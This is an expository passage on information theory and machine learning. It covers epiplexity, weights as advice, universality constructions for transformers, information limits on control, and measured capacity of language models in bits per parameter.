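Finzi and colleagues proposed their own measure, epiplexity, in January 2026. It splits the information in a dataset into structure that a learner with limited computing time can pick up and a remainder that looks random to that learner.

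Let X be a dataset drawn at random from some source, and let T be a limit on running time. Consider every program P that can, within T, both generate such datasets and calculate the probability P(X) of any given one. Recording X with the help of P takes |P| bits for the program and log2(1/P(X)) bits for the details that the program leaves open. Let P* be the program with the smallest expected total:

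P* = argmin { |P| + E[log2(1/P(X))] }.

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of this program, |P*|. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected number of bits needed to encode the remaining details, E[log2(1/P*(X))].

For a million coin tosses, the best program is a short one that treats all strings as equally likely, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is a million bits. For a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, both are tiny. English text has a lot of both, because a good predictor must contain extensive information about grammar and the world but still can't predict an author's exact words.

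A pseudorandom generator shows how computation can change these quantities. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can reliably tell from true randomness. For a generator G that turns k random bits into n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_poly(G(seed)) − H_poly(seed) > n − k − nε − c.

Here "poly" means that running time may grow only as a fixed power of the input length, ε is the tiny advantage of the best fast test over guessing, and c is a constant. Suppose a generator expands 256 random bits into a million bits, and ε and c are negligible. An observer with unlimited time finds 256 bits of entropy in the output, while an observer limited to polynomial time finds almost a million.

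The proof starts by supposing that a fast program could record the generator's output in noticeably fewer than n bits on average. The program would have to give many of those outputs unusually high probabilities. Because probabilities add up to 1, it can do this for only a small fraction of all n-bit strings. Checking whether the program gives a string a high probability would therefore be a fast way to tell the generator's output from random strings. By definition, no fast test can do this for a pseudorandom generator, so no such program exists.

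The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also shows only that computation can create apparent noise. The output's epiplexity stays close to constant, so there is almost nothing in it to learn. Finzi and colleagues also prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, a bound they admit is very modest. The evidence that computation can produce large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

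Since nobody can search through all programs, the experiments consider only neural networks. The loss curve shows how many bits per token the network still needs as training proceeds, and a simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between this curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is a million bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on examples generated by the first, and counts the bits needed to specify those examples to someone who already has the second network in its current state. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

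### What cellular automata produce

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value that depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 possible rules.

Finzi and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks of various sizes, with one to nine layers, to read a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules and estimated both kinds of information for a dataset of 100 million tokens.

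Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and the original pattern has moved 48 places to the right. The networks soon predicted the result almost perfectly, and the data had little entropy or epiplexity.

Under rule 30 the rows quickly become chaotic. The networks made no progress, even though the starting row completely determines the answer. Relative to these networks, the data was noise, with maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity.

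Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. The loss on these data fell slowly and kept falling as the researchers used more computing power. The data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

The three generating programs differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule, and they run for the same number of steps. A long computation can therefore produce data with a lot to learn or nothing at all. Synthetic data can be useful, depending on which computation produced it.

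A further experiment varied the learner's computing power. The task was to predict rule 54 over 64 steps, either in one jump or by writing out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, predicting in one jump gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity rose as the networks grew. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these networks were learning more and more about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Beyond a certain point, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. The contrast resembles that between AlphaZero's network, which has a long description but answers quickly, and minimax, which has a short description but needs far more computation.

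### Strategies that the generator never used

Predicting data can require abilities that producing it did not, so training does not necessarily limit a model to copying the process behind its data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated this with a murder mystery. To predict the name that the detective reveals at the end, a reader must work out from the clues who did it. The author may have picked the murderer first and then invented the clues, without solving the case.

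Finzi and colleagues built two small versions of this situation. In one, a program took a random row of 32 cells, applied rule 30 four times, and deleted up to five cells from the starting row. A network read what was left of the starting row and predicted the final row one cell at a time. The program only had to apply the rule and delete cells, but to predict well, the network had to infer the missing cells from the part of the final row it had already seen.

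With h cells missing, the total loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. The compute needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a strategy of testing all 2^h possible starting rows and discarding those that conflict with the part of the final row seen so far. The researchers inferred this strategy from the losses and did not find it inside the network. Epiplexity also rose with the number of missing cells.

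The other experiment used Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. For each sequence, a program drew a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate 512 symbols. The network received the table, with the entries for some symbols removed, followed by the sequence. It could read the remaining probabilities from the table but had to estimate the missing ones by counting what had followed each symbol earlier in the sequence.

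The final losses matched those of an ideal predictor that uses both methods. Epiplexity was highest when only part of the table was missing, because the network then needed both methods. The network learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence, which the generating program never did because it always had the full table.

Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor gets more computing time. With unlimited time, the difference in length disappears, because a short program can try every possible hidden cause.

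### Limits of the measure

Epiplexity depends on both the dataset and the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model can learn a great deal from the program's output, but if the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the output can fall sharply, because the model may then be able to run the code instead of discovering the patterns.

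A high epiplexity also does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first. A simple program can convert either format into the other, so an observer with unlimited time would find the same information in both. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but reconstructing the moves from the position is hard. With enough computing power, the position-first format showed the higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained both models further on judging which side stood better and on solving chess puzzles, with 50,000 examples of each task. The position-first model was clearly more accurate at judging positions, but the two models did about equally well on the puzzles.

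Even for limited observers, the size of a dataset still matters. Finzi and colleagues combine their simple estimate with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that relate a network's loss to its size and its training data. For a dataset of D tokens and networks of unlimited size, they obtain

S = (β / (1 − β)) × D0^β × D^(1 − β),

where β and D0 are constants for the type of data. (The result is in natural units, and dividing it by 0.693 gives bits.) With their constants for language, β = 0.285 and D0 = 1.49 billion tokens, a trillion tokens would yield about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 GB. That is only about 3 percent of the total information in the text, but it is the same order of magnitude as the 128 billion bits in the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. Ten times as much text would yield about five times as much structure. The figures are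 rough, since the simple estimate tends to run high and the formula assumes that the scaling laws hold far beyond the networks that researchers have tested.

### Weights as advice

If a network can contain the results of computation as well as data, its size needs a different interpretation. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) borrows one from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. There, a program with "advice" receives an extra string that depends only on the length of the program's input. The string's length can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, but the string may be arbitrarily hard to compute.

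A book of logarithm tables works in much the same way. The definition of a logarithm takes a few lines and determines every number in the book, so the tables have a low Kolmogorov complexity, but calculating them by hand took years. Anyone who owned the book could multiply large numbers in a minute by looking up two logarithms and adding them.

Fortnow argues that the weights of a neural network are advice in this sense, and Pathak's *Paper Review* describes training as the process that finds this advice. Leading models have about a trillion parameters and process about a million tokens at a time, so the number of parameters is roughly the square of the input length. Training takes months and uses hundreds of trillions of tokens, while answering a question takes seconds or minutes. The weights are partly a lossy compression of the training data, but they also make it unnecessary to repeat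 the long computation that produced them. *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, describes them as a compressed view of the data together with the extra computation needed to process it.

The analogy is loose in places. Advice applies to inputs of every length, but a model has a fixed maximum input length. Fortnow also concedes that it would be a stretch to call training time exponential in the input length, although training clearly takes far longer than answering. He adds that new weights can improve a model's reasoning, not just its knowledge, but finds this harder to capture mathematically.

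Fortnow also proves that limited computing time can prevent a model from learning what its data contain. Suppose a model trains on the output of a pseudorandom generator and predicts it at least as well as uniform guessing. If the model runs fast enough and gives no string too small a probability, its predictions must be almost identical to uniform guessing. An observer with unlimited time could identify the generator's possible outputs and predict far better.

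Sometimes good weights exist but training can't find them. For example, a dataset might contain encrypted messages, each followed by its plain text, all encrypted with the same secret key. A network with the key in its weights could decrypt every new message. The key is short, and enough examples would determine it. But a training method that could find it efficiently and reliably would break the cipher. Neither the size of the dataset nor the size of the network explains this failure.

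### Facts that the data never carried

The data processing inequality still rules out learning facts that have no connection to the data. In the experiment with missing cells, more computing power brought the loss down to h bits but no lower. Those bits came from random choices that the visible part of the starting row did not reflect, so the network could learn them only from the final row as it appeared. Similarly, AlphaZero can work out a strong reply to an opening but not who won a particular tournament.

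A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits. If nothing in the training data depends on the number, a model has one chance in ten billion of guessing it, however long it trains or reasons. Synthetic data doesn't improve those odds unless the program that generates it has access to the number. A program without access to it might still improve a model's arithmetic, for example by computing the answers to millions of new problems.

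A dataset can determine facts that are not recorded in it. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unknown planet from small irregularities in Uranus's motion, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. The information was already in the tables of Uranus's past positions, but extracting it took a long calculation. No calculation from those tables could have revealed what astronomers would name the planet.

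## What prompts, tools and observations add in theory

The simplest form of the bound on outputs applies to a program that reads nothing, but AI systems read prompts, search results and measurements. This input raises the bound by the amount the system reads. It also changes what a small network can do, because a prompt can contain a program. In theory, one fixed network can carry out any computation given the right instructions.

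### The bound with input

Suppose a system has weights of N bits, reads O bits from outside while it works, and uses R random bits. Anyone who has the weights, a record of everything the system read and a list of the random bits can replay the whole session. Whenever the system asks for input, the replay program supplies the next item on record. The output comes out the same, so

K(output) ≤ N + O + R + c.

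Here c covers the program that runs the network, the scaffolding and a little bookkeeping. Even 10,000 lines of scaffolding add very little compared with the weights of a large model.

A model's context includes its own earlier output, but this doesn't count towards O because the replay regenerates it. A model that reasons for a million tokens before it answers gets more computing time but adds no bits to O.

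A single full context holds far fewer bits than the weights, but a system can read one context after another. After about 7,500 contexts of a million tokens each, all new material, it has read as many bits as the 16-bit weights of the 8-billion-parameter model contain.

Tools differ in how much they add. A code interpreter is a fixed program, so the replay can include a copy of it instead of a record of its results. If a model uses the interpreter for a million digits of pi and a thousand other calculations, the answers together raise the bound by no more than the interpreter's length. Such a tool makes the model faster and more accurate. A search engine or a thermometer supplies information the replay cannot regenerate, so its results count in full toward the bound.

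Some systems come close to the bound. A program of a few lines that copies a file to its output can produce a book its programmer never read, and nearly all the complexity of the output comes from the file.

### Counting observations and actions

An N-bit program that works alone has about 2^N possible outputs. A commenter in an online discussion argues that after O bits of observations and A bits of actions, there are more like 2^(N+O+A) possible outcomes. The commenter concedes that this is an overestimate and that the right quantity to add to N is the joint entropy of the observations and actions. By that measure, a deterministic program's actions add nothing.

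A tiny example shows why. Let N, O and A all equal 1. There are two programs, one that copies the bit it observes and one that flips it. The formula allows eight combinations of program, observation and action, but only four can occur:

| Program | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 1 | 1 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 |
| Flip | 1 | 0 |

The program and the observation together determine the action, so the count is 2^(N+O). If the program also uses R random bits, the count rises to 2^(N+O+R).

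Actions still affect which observations arrive. A model's choice of search term determines which page it reads, and an experiment can reveal something that waiting would not. But the information gained this way is counted in O. Actions can also have complicated consequences. If a single push topples a bookcase, describing where every book lands takes many bits. Those bits come from the state of the room and the bookcase, so they don't give the program more control over the result.

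The count of 2^(N+O) covers all N-bit programs together. A deterministic model with fixed weights is only one of those programs, so O bits of input can lead to at most 2^O different outputs. For example, a 20-bit prompt can lead to at most about a million. But a prompt that stays in the context can also change how the model responds to everything that follows, so the same weights can behave in up to 2^P different ways, where P is the length of the prompt in bits.

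### Programs as input

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single machine can imitate all others. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a finite set of states, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and does what that machine would do.

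The table of a universal machine can be tiny. Neary and Woods published one in 2009 with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has 30 entries. Each entry needs one bit for the symbol, one for the direction and four for the next state or a signal to stop, so the whole table takes 180 bits. With enough tape and time, this machine can run any program that a modern computer can run, a property called Turing completeness.

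This is consistent with the bound, because the program on the tape counts as input. A machine described by 180 bits can produce output with a complexity of a billion bits, but almost all of those bits must come from the tape. Therefore, if a network is large enough to follow instructions, its number of parameters places hardly any limit on which computations it can perform when the program is in the prompt.

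### A transformer that executes its prompt

Most language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to find relevant tokens in the context. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt. The same prompt works for every input to that function, whatever the input's length.

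The network uses only 23 different tokens. Its prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of binary digits. Each instruction moves a head by one cell, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, or stops the machine. A jump can cover any distance, which would normally require an unlimited number of tokens, so the prompt writes the distance as a row of plus or minus signs. One example program checks whether the brackets in a text balance.

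The transformer executes the program by writing each step in its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The network has no other place to store the contents of the tapes. To read a cell, it computes the position of the head from the recorded moves and uses attention to find what the program wrote there. The input enters the same way, as a series of imaginary steps that write it onto a tape.

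The network cannot have memorised all the functions, since there are infinitely many and its size is finite. The prompt cannot list all the answers either, because there may be infinitely many inputs. The construction is also fairly efficient. If a two-tape Turing machine takes t steps, the transformer's chain of thought takes a number of tokens proportional to t.

The proof assumes that the chain of thought can be as long as necessary and that arithmetic is exact. It also assumes that attention goes entirely to the best-matching token, or is split equally among tied tokens, whereas real transformers spread it over many tokens. The arithmetic need not be exact, but the required precision still grows with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. In a text of a million tokens, the attention scores that must be distinguished may differ by only about 10^−30, up to a constant factor.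 Distinguishing them takes roughly 100 bits, whereas developers often store a parameter in 16. A file of fixed size would therefore fail on long enough computations.

### Fixed precision and a longer window

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) removed the need for growing precision. Its construction keeps both the number of parameters and the number of bits in each parameter fixed. Only the context window, the stretch of recent tokens that the network can read, has to grow.

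Their transformer imitates a machine whose memory is a queue. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front and adds a new one at the back according to its rules. A context window behaves much like this queue, because the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. Each token records a symbol and the machine's current state. The transformer needs only one layer, in which attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token and the rest of the layer looks up the rule. The queue can hold the tape of a Turing machine, and the tape's contents cycle through it repeatedly.

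If the Turing machine is universal, a single transformer can run any program in its prompt. Li and Wang also determine exactly how much a given window allows. Let s(n) be a memory size that is at least as large as the input length n. They prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)].

The left side is the set of yes-or-no problems that transformers of constant size can solve with a window proportional to s(n). The right side is the set that Turing machines can solve with memory proportional to s(n). The queue construction proves that the transformers can solve every problem on the right. A Turing machine can simulate such a transformer with memory proportional to s(n) by storing the tokens in the transformer's window, so the transformer cannot solve any problem that requires more memory than that.

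Earlier constructions needed a window that grew with the running time. The difference matters for problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program searching for a solution needs to store only the current position and a modest amount of other information, but the search may take an enormous number of steps.

The smaller window makes the simulation slower. If the Turing machine takes t steps and uses s cells, the transformer writes on the order of t × s tokens. A program of a million steps that uses 10,000 cells could require about ten billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that would take more than three years, whereas an ordinary computer can carry out a million simple steps in about a millisecond.

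The proof makes the same simplifying assumption about attention and does not limit the length of the chain of thought. The network also needs a signal that marks the token at the far end of the window. When the window grows, somebody has to move this marker according to a simple formula, but the other parameters stay the same.

With a fixed window and no outside storage, the system is not Turing complete in the strict sense. A window of a million tokens has at most about 2^17,000,000 possible contents. A deterministic model that hasn't stopped after that many steps must repeat itself forever. The number of possible contents has more than five million digits, so running time will be the tighter limit in practice.

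### A universal machine in a released model

Both of these networks are mathematical constructions that nobody trained. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) instead used an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. Without changing its weights, they looked for a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that would make it run a universal machine.

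They used a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. It consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system finds the rule that matches the first few symbols, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. For instance, the rules a → a, b → b and c → c turn the string abc into bca, then cab, and so on.

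Schuurmans and colleagues translated the universal machine with 15 states into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, each of which depends on only two symbols. They put all the rules in the system prompt. For each step, a simple loop outside the model adds the next two symbols to this prompt, calls the model and appends its answer to the string. They tested each rule separately, and the model gave the correct output for all of them. Because any computation of the universal machine consists of these steps, they concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

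This conclusion assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the researchers set it to choose its most probable token every time and fixed its random seeds. The conclusion also depends on the loop, which keeps a string of unlimited length and moves along it. Schuurmans and colleagues regard the loop as a natural extension of how language models generate text, so they describe the model as unaided. A critic could reply that the loop supplies the unlimited memory, without which the system would not be universal.

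The researchers also prove that the same kind of loop can make a 4-gram model universal, even though such a model is just a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it. The 2,027 rules would fit into about 7 kilobytes, and a program that looked them up could replace Gemini. The experiment shows that a trained model can reliably follow a long list of unfamiliar rules, but universality alone is weak evidence of ability.

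The simulation is also extremely slow. When the string has 100 symbols, moving the universal machine's head one cell to the left takes 200 calls to the model. A move to the right takes 980,400, because the string must pass through the loop many times before the new position is marked. A model that made one mistake in every 100,000 calls would make about ten mistakes during that move.

### What the prompt has to supply

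The universality theorems prove that a suitable prompt exists for every computable function, but the prompt may be very long. By the same reasoning as for outputs, a function f must satisfy

K(f) ≤ N + P + c,

where P is the length of the prompt in bits. Consider again a table of random answers to all yes-or-no questions of 37 bits, which has a complexity of about 137 billion bits. A small hand-built network contributes almost nothing, so the prompt must contain the whole table. With 23 different tokens, each token carries about 4.5 bits, and the prompt would need at least 30 billion of them.

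Somebody also has to find the prompt. A prompt that makes a small network print a proof of an open conjecture may work only because it contains the proof, in which case writing the prompt is as hard as proving the conjecture.

Li and Wang point out that a fixed transformer could itself search for the program, using a method of Leonid Levin's that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. When solutions are easy to check, this method is as fast as the best possible program, up to a constant factor. But that factor roughly doubles with each additional bit in the best program, so for a 300-bit program it is on the order of 10^90.

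Trained models are useful partly because they don't need complete instructions. A hand-built interpreter could translate a letter into French only if its prompt contained a translation program, including a dictionary and a grammar. A large language model can do it from a request of a few words, because its weights already contain most of what the task requires. More parameters can hold more of this knowledge, so shorter prompts can be enough.

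The theorems establish that some weights would let a network follow arbitrary programs, but none shows that training leads to those weights. Schuurmans and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on universality, and they avoid the problem in their own experiment by using a trained model. But the experiment tests rules that the researchers had already worked out, so it doesn't show that the model could have devised the program.

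### How much observations can improve control

An AI system that acts in the world also needs to know the state of the world. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd (2001) prove a limit, which they first published in 2000, on how much this information can help. They measure control by the reduction in entropy, so a controller does well if it can bring a system from many possible states into a few.

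Let X be the initial state of the system, X' its final state and C the action that the controller chooses. A controller that acts blindly chooses C without any information about X. For a controller that observes the system first, Touchette and Lloyd prove that

H(X) − H(X') ≤ B + I(X;C),

where B is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind action can achieve from any starting distribution. The mutual information I(X;C) is the information about the initial state that the controller's choice of action reflects.

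Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and a controller that wants it off can either press the switch or leave it alone. If the controller acts blindly, neither action reduces the uncertainty, so B is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller receives one bit and can always turn the lamp off, removing one bit of entropy. A sensor that is right nine times out of ten provides about 0.53 bits, like the witness to the coin toss. The lamp then ends up off 90 percent of the time, and its entropy falls by the same 0.53 bits, the most the theorem allows.

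The proof treats a controller that has made its observation as a blind controller with less uncertainty about the initial state. The observation reduces the entropy of that state by I(X;C) on average. The action can then remove at most B more, because B is the limit for every starting distribution. The online explanation *Proof Explained* points out that the inequality also sets a minimum on information. If a controller reduces entropy by more than B, its actions must carry at least the excess as information about the environment.

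An observation helps only if the controller uses it well. Suppose an object's position and a sensor's error both follow bell curves of the same width. The sensor then provides half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the object back by the full distance the sensor reports, the position stays as uncertain as before, because the sensor's error has replaced the original uncertainty. Moving it back by half that distance lowers the uncertainty by the full half bit.

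The idea goes back to the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose a system faces eight possible disturbances and has four responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The system must use at least one response for two or more disturbances, so there will be at least two outcomes. In bits, 3 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leave at least 1 bit of variation in the outcome. Ashby counts the available responses, while Touchette and Lloyd measure how much information the chosen response carries about the disturbance. A controller that picks among four responses at random has four responses by Ashby's count, but its choice carries no information about the disturbance.

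The common summary of the theorem, that each observed bit is worth at most one bit of control, is true only relative to B, which can be much larger than what a blind controller could achieve in the actual situation. Suppose a device stores a million random bits and erases them all if somebody enters a random 50-bit password. The expected reduction in entropy from one blind guess is less than a billionth of a bit. A controller that can read the password removes a million bits after observing 50. The theorem still holds, because B includes the case in which the password is known from the start. A short search result could be similarly useful to an AI system that has everything else it needs for a task.

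Controlling some systems requires a continuing supply of information. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic process, in which small differences between states grow rapidly, and used a standard feedback method to keep it near an unstable point. In one case, uncertainty grew by about 0.59 bits per step, or a factor of 1.5. The theorem implies that the controlled states must spread over a range at least about 1.5 times as wide as the sensor's resolution. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, the range was slightly wider than this minimum. The calculation does not include the size of the controller. Narrowing the range further would take more information, from a sharper sensor or from combining several readings.

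## Experiments on storing facts in weights and looking them up

A file of N bits can hold at most N bits of facts, and trained networks hold far fewer. Most measurements of storage capacity fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, although a parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits. A network that learns to query a database can look up any number of facts without needing more parameters, but it depends on the database and on sending the right queries.

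### Measuring capacity with random text

When a model completes a sentence from its training data, it may have memorised the sentence or just know the language well. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training networks on random text, in which no token helps predict another.

They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. After training, they calculated how many bits the network still needed to encode each sequence. The difference is what the network had stored about a sequence x:

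memorised bits = 704 − log2(1/p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the trained network gives to x. If it gives every token a probability of one half, it needs 64 bits for the sequence and has stored the other 640. If it gives every token a probability of 1/2,048, it has stored nothing.

The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. They memorised small datasets completely. With more data, the total number of memorised bits levelled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the capacity. Capacity was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a network with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 3.1 MB, in weights that occupied 13.7 MB.

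These networks used 16-bit parameters. When Morris and colleagues repeated the measurements with 32-bit parameters, the average rose from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so doubling the file size increased capacity by only 9 percent. Training does not always find the best weights, so networks trained with a better method might store more.

### Measuring capacity with biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already measured capacity for facts stated in ordinary sentences. A program generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and wrote their biographies in varied wording. Apart from the name, each person takes about 47.6 bits to describe, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reused the test. The biographies also gave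 the city where each person worked, but this added no bits because the employer determined the city.

After training on each fact 1,000 times, the networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their size and shape. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce this, so the stored facts amounted to about a quarter of the file size at that precision. Rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

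*Bits and Memories* (2026) reports a similar pattern for passages that language models had memorised word for word. Rounding to 8 bits did almost no harm. At 4 bits, a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three quarters of its memorised passages but, by the paper's measure, slightly less than half of its general capability.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. One design with 32 interchangeable parts used just 8.8 percent of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary network with the same total. For storing facts, the total number of parameters matters much more than the number used for each token.

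At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Their estimate assumes that these texts, about 20.5 billion words without overlaps, contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

Networks use their weights less efficiently when trained on real data. When the networks saw each fact only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was also junk, their capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Starting every useful text with the same special token reduced that loss to a factor of 2, apparently because the networks learned to prioritize texts that began with it. A website's name at the top of each page could serve the same purpose.

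### Why the figures differ

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter. Their transformers had only roughly 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, and each training example had a single random answer worth less than 7 bits. They trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. Both techniques discourage memorisation and probably explain much of the low figure. Song and Ye describe their results as the storage these networks achieved under particular settings, which may be less than the architecture's maximum.

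How much a network stores also depends on how long it trains. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-text test on a network with 2.2 million parameters. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the figure was still rising slowly.

The number of bits a parameter stores depends partly on where it is in the network. Tan and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters stored 2.03 bits per parameter in the attention layers and 3.06 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Prompt tuning, which trains only a few lists of numbers placed before the text, stored just 0.19 bits per parameter.

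In another test, an adapter attached to a frozen network with random weights stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The random network could not give any token a probability above about 2 percent, however much information the adapter contained. When Tan and colleagues added one adjustable number that multiplied the network's output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

| Measurement | Material | Bits per parameter |
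|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit parameters | Random text | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit parameters | Random text | 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole network | Random text | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on the same network | Random text | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Biographies | 1 |
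| Song and Ye | One random answer per example | 0.785 |

The figure for biographies may be lower than the figure for random text partly because it excludes what the network must learn about how the sentences work, whereas every memorised bit of random text counts.

Larger networks store more and memorise faster. In experiments with random binary sequences, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that large models can memorise a sequence after one exposure. Earlier training on random sequences also reduced the number of exposures a network needed to memorise a new one.

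### Whether facts can outgrow parameters

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, explain how a network can store facts at a rate nearly proportional to its size. Give every name x and every answer y a random list of d numbers, written e(x) and u(y), and scale each list to length 1. To store the answer f(x) for every x, add up one d-by-d table for each fact:

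W = sum over all x of u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ.

Recalling a fact means multiplying W by e(x) and choosing the answer whose list best matches the result. The table for x contributes exactly u(f(x)). Each of the other tables contributes very little, because random lists of many numbers are almost perpendicular to one another. These small errors add up as the number of facts grows, but the right answer is still the best match as long as that number stays below d² by a modest logarithmic factor. Since W has d² parameters, it can store nearly one fact per parameter.

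This simple version requires a different answer for each name, but adding a feed-forward layer removes the restriction. Nichani and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can store facts in this way even when irrelevant tokens surround the question. They also prove that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

Other theorems construct networks that memorise N answers with only about √N parameters, but Nichani and colleagues point out that each of those parameters needs about √N bits. A million facts would take roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each, which is still a million bits.

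In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenged the linear relationship with experiments. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They searched extensively for good training settings and showed the network each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a network needed to memorise every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each doubling of the facts added about the same amount to the width.

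The attention and feed-forward layers of such a network contain 12d² + 15d parameters, so they grew very slowly. But the network also has a table with a row of d numbers for every subject, object and relation, and in these experiments the number of rows grew in step with the number of facts. The total number of parameters therefore grew slightly faster than the number of facts. Most of the required growth can take place in the table, and the result is consistent with the counting limit.

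Basareh and colleagues give a good reason to doubt some published estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about one trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata, a large public database of facts, in 100 passes through the data. In the same 2024 work, recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes, so a smaller model trained for longer might be enough.

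### When the data exceed the capacity

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 to 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 GB, which is between an eighth and a quarter of its 16 GB file. The earlier limit of 39 billion independent facts with ten possible answers each falls to about 5 to 9 billion.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at around 7 TB. That is 2,000 to 3,500 times the model's capacity. The 7 TB estimate works out to less than 4 bits per token, about what good compression might achieve. At 17 bits per token, the text would take 32 TB.

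Once a network has reached its capacity on random text, it can only store less about each sequence as the dataset grows. With real text, it can also use what passages have in common. Morris and colleagues trained networks on web pages with duplicates removed. A network's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of information in the dataset approached its capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This rise and fall in error is known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without enough space to store passages separately has to rely on what they share, and so learns general patterns.

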